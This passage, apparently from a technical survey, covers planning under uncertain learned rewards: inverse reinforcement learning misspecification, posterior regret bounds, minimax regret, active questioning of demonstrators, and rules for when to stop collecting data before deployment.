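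Small errors in the transition model add up. If rewards lie in [−1, 1], γ = 0.9, and the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state at every step, the true return can be up to 1.8 below the computed one, where returns range from −10 to 10. A planner who trusts the 1% figure can subtract 1.8 from the floor and keep a valid guarantee. A true reward outside R is a bigger problem, because the planner rarely knows how far outside it lies.

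### A wrong model of the demonstrator

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, after removing differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. At a distance of 0, the rankings are identical. At 0.5, the adjusted rewards, treated as vectors, are 60 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean they are unrelated.

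If the planner's discount factor differs even slightly from the demonstrator's, it is impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds whether the demonstrator is flawless or makes random mistakes under either of the two common models. Wrong transition probabilities have the same effect if rewards can depend on the next state.

A small error in γ can make the planner exclude the true reward. Suppose the demonstrator can either do nothing or sign a contract that pays 92 at once and then costs 10 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted later costs come to 90, so the demonstrator signs and gains 2. A planner who assumes γ = 0.91 puts those costs at 101.1 and concludes that signing loses 9.1. The planner's set then excludes the true reward for any ε below 9.1.

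Skalse and Abate also show that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to completely wrong rewards. Under the random-mistake model, a demonstrator who picks the first of two actions 50.1% of the time and one who picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but telling them apart would take a huge number of recordings.

These theorems concern methods that infer a single reward, and a worst-case planner can partly avoid the problem. In the contract example, setting ε = 10 brings the true reward back into R. In the 50.1% example, the planner can keep both rewards, and confusing them loses little value because the actions differ by only 0.004λ. The distance measure classifies this confusion as a serious error because it ignores the size of a reward. These results are a reason to choose a generous ε and to allow for a range of discount factors.

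If the planner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, assuming the wrong λ is harmless in theory. A planner who assumes twice the true λ infers rewards twice as large, which rank policies in the same way. With few demonstrations, however, a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's skill does real damage, as an experiment below shows.

Better models of people would help, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no realistic model will be free of error. For example, people seem to discount the future hyperbolically instead of exponentially, and they are often averse to risk. Learning the model of human error from the same data as the reward doesn't solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that prefers simple explanations will always find degenerate ones that fit the data equally well. Mistakes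 about which options a person had can also be catastrophic. If a driver takes the slow road because the bridge is closed, a learner that doesn't know about the closure will infer that the driver likes slow roads.

A planner can test whether R excludes the true reward by looking for two options, A and B, where A is at least as good as B under every reward in R. If the person clearly prefers B, the true reward is outside R. This test works even when R contains constant rewards, which make a simple check of whether the data fit uninformative.

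### A missing feature

A feature the planner left out is harder to notice. Suppose the bottom route in the two-route example passes a school, and the noise there lowers the return by 50. If noise isn't among the features, the computed floor is still 90, but the true return could be as low as 40. More demonstrations may worsen the problem, because they can narrow the range of weights on the listed features and so make a wrong answer look more certain.

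If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two trajectories with equal feature totals have equal returns under every reward in R. A person who reliably prefers one of them must care about something that the features omit. A planner could test for such omissions directly by searching for these pairs and asking people to choose between them. It could also show people the finished policy where the list of features seems most doubtful.

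### A set that is too wide or too narrow

A set of possible rewards can contain the true reward and still be too wide to be useful. Suppose a delivery robot gets 0 for staying in its dock, and the data show only that a delivery is worth between −5 and 10. The maximin policy is to stay in the dock, because a delivery could be worth −5. This guarantees a reward of 0, but a robot with no data could guarantee the same, and by staying the robot may be giving up as much as 10.

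If the set of rewards consistent with the data is very narrow, as when ε = 0 and the environment is unchanged, the planner may just copy the demonstrator. To see how much a policy's floor depends on the demonstrator being flawless, the planner can raise ε and recompute the floor. In the two-route example, this lowers the floor for the top route but not for the bottom one.

### A bound from sampled rewards

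Planners who have a posterior can estimate how much a policy might be losing. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that works for any policy, including one that someone wrote by hand:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior, scaled so that the absolute values of the feature weights add up to 1.
2. Compute the policy's regret under each reward.
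3. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the one in position k, where k is Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

Here α is the share of the posterior that the bound should cover, and z is 1.64 for 95% confidence. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, the uncorrected estimate of the quantile is the 1,900th regret. The correction moves it to the 1,916th, in case the sample contains too few bad rewards. With 100 samples, it moves from the 95th to the 99th. The formula assumes independent samples, but successive samples from a random walk are not independent, so the planner should draw more than the formula implies.

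Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain. They compared it with an older bound by Syed and Schapire, which depends only on how accurately the demonstrations reveal the expert's feature totals.

| Demonstrations | Bound from the posterior, α = 0.95 | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |
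| 23,146 | not tried | 0.94 |

The new bound, computed from the posterior, was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of cases. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to get as low as the new one does with one. No policy's regret can exceed 10 in these grids, so the older bound gave no information with nine demonstrations. However, only the new bound requires a model of the demonstrator's mistakes.

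In the experiment with noisy demonstrators, the demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time. When the planner assumed moderate skill (β between 1 and 10), the bounds were highly accurate. At β = 50, the method treated mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bound was often below the true regret. Extra sampling would not fix this, because the confidence correction covers only sampling error.

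A second test ranked three driving policies using one demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit anything. The last column gives a worst-case bound, computed by putting all the reward weight on the feature where the policy differs most from the demonstration.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Bound from feature totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
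| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because spending more time in the right lane changes the feature totals more than hitting cars does. The bound ignores what the demonstrator chose to do in each situation. A worst case can mislead in this way when it is taken over a set of rewards that ignores most of the evidence.

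### Whether the data are good enough

If a policy's largest regret is too high, the planner may have chosen a poor policy or may not have enough data. Lazzati and Metelli, in their paper on robustness, define a quantity that separates these cases. Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x when r is the true reward. The uninformativeness of the data for a task is

min over x of max over r in R of L(r, x)

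which is the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee. For planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret, so the uninformativeness is the minimax regret.

For the delivery robot, staying in the dock has a largest regret of 10. Making the delivery with probability 2/3 lowers this to 3.33, and no policy does better. A planner that can tolerate an expected regret of 5 can therefore switch to this policy without collecting more data, but a planner with a limit of 2 needs more data because no policy meets that limit with the current data.

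The measure depends on the task as well as the data. In Alice's example, six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, and the uninformativeness is half the width, 0.82. The estimate was off by only 0.19, but the planner couldn't have determined that from the feedback. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set could have given an error of 1.64. The same feedback might be more than enough for a different task, such as comparing two policies that meet almost the same objects.

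Lazzati and Metelli also prove that their algorithm estimates this number accurately from a finite amount of data, under the margin condition described earlier. Most reward-learning methods don't produce such an estimate, so their users can't tell whether the result is safe to deploy.

### Asking about what matters

When the data aren't good enough, the planner has to decide what to ask. In the two-route example, the candidate rewards are mixtures with a share t of w2, and the minimax regret is 6.67. Suppose the planner asks whether the top route is at least as good as the bottom one. A "yes" means t is at most 1/3, and a "no" means it is higher. Either way, the planner knows the best route and the regret drops to zero, although t could still be anywhere in a wide range.

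Regan and Boutilier tested how well this works in larger problems. Their planner starts with an upper and a lower limit for the reward of each action in each state. A user then answers questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", with b halfway between the limits, so either answer halves the gap. People find such numbers hard to judge, but the question can be rephrased as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

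They compared two ways of choosing the state and action to ask about. The simple one picks the widest gap. The other multiplies each gap by how often the current policy takes that action in that state, or how often the adversary's rival policy does, whichever is greater, and picks the largest product. A reward that neither policy ever collects can't affect the current regret, so the second rule doesn't ask about it. They combined each rule with both maximin and minimax-regret planning, which gave four procedures. (Under maximin there is no rival, and the second rule uses only the maximin policy's frequencies.)

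The first test used 20 random Markov decision processes, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With regret-based planning and the second rule, the minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The total width of the gaps was then still 67.8% of the original. Asking about the widest gap instead cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The regret-guided method used no questions on most state-action pairs and up to eight on a few important ones.

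The planner usually had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but needed many more to prove it. Someone who stops at 50 probably has a good policy but can't rule out a bad one, so whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad policy would do.

The second test was a computing task in which a controller divides three units of resources between two servers as demand changes. With 90 states and ten actions, it has 900 state-action pairs. The planner knew that servers benefit from more resources, but not by how much, and each answer required a server to run a computationally intensive simulation. After 200 questions, both the minimax regret and the true regret were almost zero. The regret-guided planner's questions had covered 12% of the pairs, while the maximin planner's had covered 68%. This test used the faster approximation, which can understate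 regret, so the result is strong evidence but not proof that the minimax regret was almost zero.

Regret-guided questions soon led to higher worst-case returns than maximin-guided ones, even though maximin planning optimizes the worst-case return. One likely reason is that when each reward has separate limits, maximin depends only on the lower limits. A "no" answer lowers an upper limit, which leaves the maximin policy unchanged but can reduce regret by ruling out a rival policy.

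The answers in these experiments were simulated from a known reward and were always correct. With human answers, one mistake could permanently remove the true reward from the set.

### Asking for demonstrations

The planner can also request demonstrations from starting states it chooses. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing the states where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict can fail completely. The paper's example is a grid with a jail that the agent can't leave, where all actions are equally good. A demonstrator there acts at random, so its next action never becomes predictable. An earlier method that chose states this way started every demonstration in the jail and learned nothing.

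In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) instead use the robot's likely losses to decide where to request demonstrations. For each starting state, the robot uses the sampling method above to compute a high quantile of its regret. It then requests a demonstration from the state where this quantile is highest. In one test with a barrier and few informative states, choosing states at random took 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst actual regret below 0.01. The advantage was much smaller in grids where nearly every state was informative.

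The robot can also show its own behaviour and let a person mark the good and bad parts. In tests of this kind, a method that chose trajectories by information gain learned more per question than the risk-aware method of Brown and colleagues, but it took 866 seconds to choose each trajectory, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method.

One weakness of the risk-aware rule is that high regret from a starting state may come from a bad choice many steps later, and asking about that later state would be more useful. Bajgar and colleagues therefore classify each action of the current policy as correct, nearly correct or wrong, and request the demonstration that should reveal the most about these labels. In a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting states, a version of this method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero true regret within 50 requests and clearly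 beat the risk-aware rule. In a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two performed about equally well.

They also prove the first limit on the expected number of requests when demonstrators make random mistakes. For ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 2, a tolerated regret of 1 and 95% confidence, the limit is about 1.4 billion requests. The theorem therefore shows that the process ends, but the limit is too large to help plan how much of a demonstrator's time to schedule.

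### Asking for comparisons

Comparisons take less effort than demonstrations, and much of the work in 2026 concerns which comparisons to request. A common rule is to pick the one whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) builds on this rule for neural reward models. The rule suits a planner who wants to learn the reward itself, but some of that information may not help identify the best policy.

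*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) chooses comparisons whose winner is still in doubt. Suppose there are 100 separate pairs to judge, 99 with a clear winner and one with a margin of only 0.1. A rule that only reduces uncertainty spreads its questions evenly and needs on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000 answers. A rule that drops each pair once the winner is clear needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

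A robot can use the demonstrations to decide what to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider people who teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee and pay attention to a laptop but not to how close the cup comes to a person. Their method keeps what the robot learned about features the demonstrations taught well, discards what it learned about features they taught poorly, and sets the weights of features that don't matter close to zero. Active learning starts from this estimate, and the most informative comparisons are then about the poorly taught features. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on. In simulations, the new starting point beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when questions were few. In a user study, both the starting point and the robot's explanations improved the learned reward.

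The third group is a risk for worst-case planning because a language model estimates which features are irrelevant, and wrongly judging a feature irrelevant amounts to leaving it out. The mistake could go unnoticed in the explanations, because people who concentrate on the named features may not mention anything else. A cautious planner could keep a wide range for every feature that might cause serious harm, even if the language model judges it irrelevant.

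Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used comparisons to learn how people weigh the goals of organ allocation, such as survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and fairness. Participants compared overall results of the system instead of individual patients. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and the size of the remaining set shows how accurate the estimate is. This accuracy can be certified only after the answers are in, with no advance limit on the number of questions, so they added a second phase with a proven limit on the expected number. Participants needed about 40 questions each.

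Under the combined preferences, the current US allocation policy achieved 0.66 of the best result possible with hindsight, and the optimized policy achieved 0.95. This large gain can't show whether the weights are right, because the same weights define the score.

Zilberstein and colleagues also allow for imprecise answers. If a person says that x is better than y, the researchers conclude only that x is at most a margin δ worse than y. This protects the set against small errors of judgement, but not against misunderstood questions.

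### When to stop

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) have the robot stop asking for demonstrations when a high-confidence bound on its regret falls below a threshold that the user sets. Stopping when the policy stops changing can be premature, because several demonstrations in a row may repeat the same information. They divide the regret under each sampled reward by the gap in expected return between the best policy and a random one, so a user can ask for "at most 30% of the loss of acting at random" without knowing the reward's units. If a trusted policy already exists, the robot can instead stop once it is confident that its own policy is better by a given percentage.

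In a study with 11 people and a threshold of 30%, the robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% of the states in a grid task and 25% in a driving task. When it instead waited for the policy to settle, it needed demonstrations in 45% and 69% of the states. People rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations, the robot rarely stopped too early when no more than about a fifth of the demonstrations were flawed. Letting it choose where to request demonstrations reduced the number needed by about 13%.

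Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the person use the same features. Their percentages also hide the stakes, since 30% of the loss of acting at random is harmless in a game and may be intolerable near lava. For a planner who works with a consistent set, these ideas suggest the following rule:

1. Before asking anything, fix the largest acceptable regret, the lowest acceptable return (if the reward has a meaningful zero) and a budget of questions.
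2. After each answer, update R, recompute the policy and calculate its largest regret and its floor exactly.
3. If either is unacceptable, ask the question most likely to change the policy, and return to step 2.
4. If both are acceptable, test R on new comparisons that it should predict, including some from the place where the agent will act. If an answer contradicts R, widen the margins or add a feature, and return to step 2.
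5. Deploy the policy if it passes. If the budget runs out first, keep using a trusted policy or leave the task to a person.

In the two-route example, suppose the largest acceptable regret is 5 and the lowest acceptable return is 80. The initial regret of 6.67 is too high, so the planner asks whether the top route is at least as good as the bottom one. The person says yes, and the planner allows for an error of up to δ = 2 in the answer. The share t of w2 is then at most 0.4, so the top route has a regret of at most 2 and a return of at least 88. Both are acceptable, so the planner can go on to test the set.
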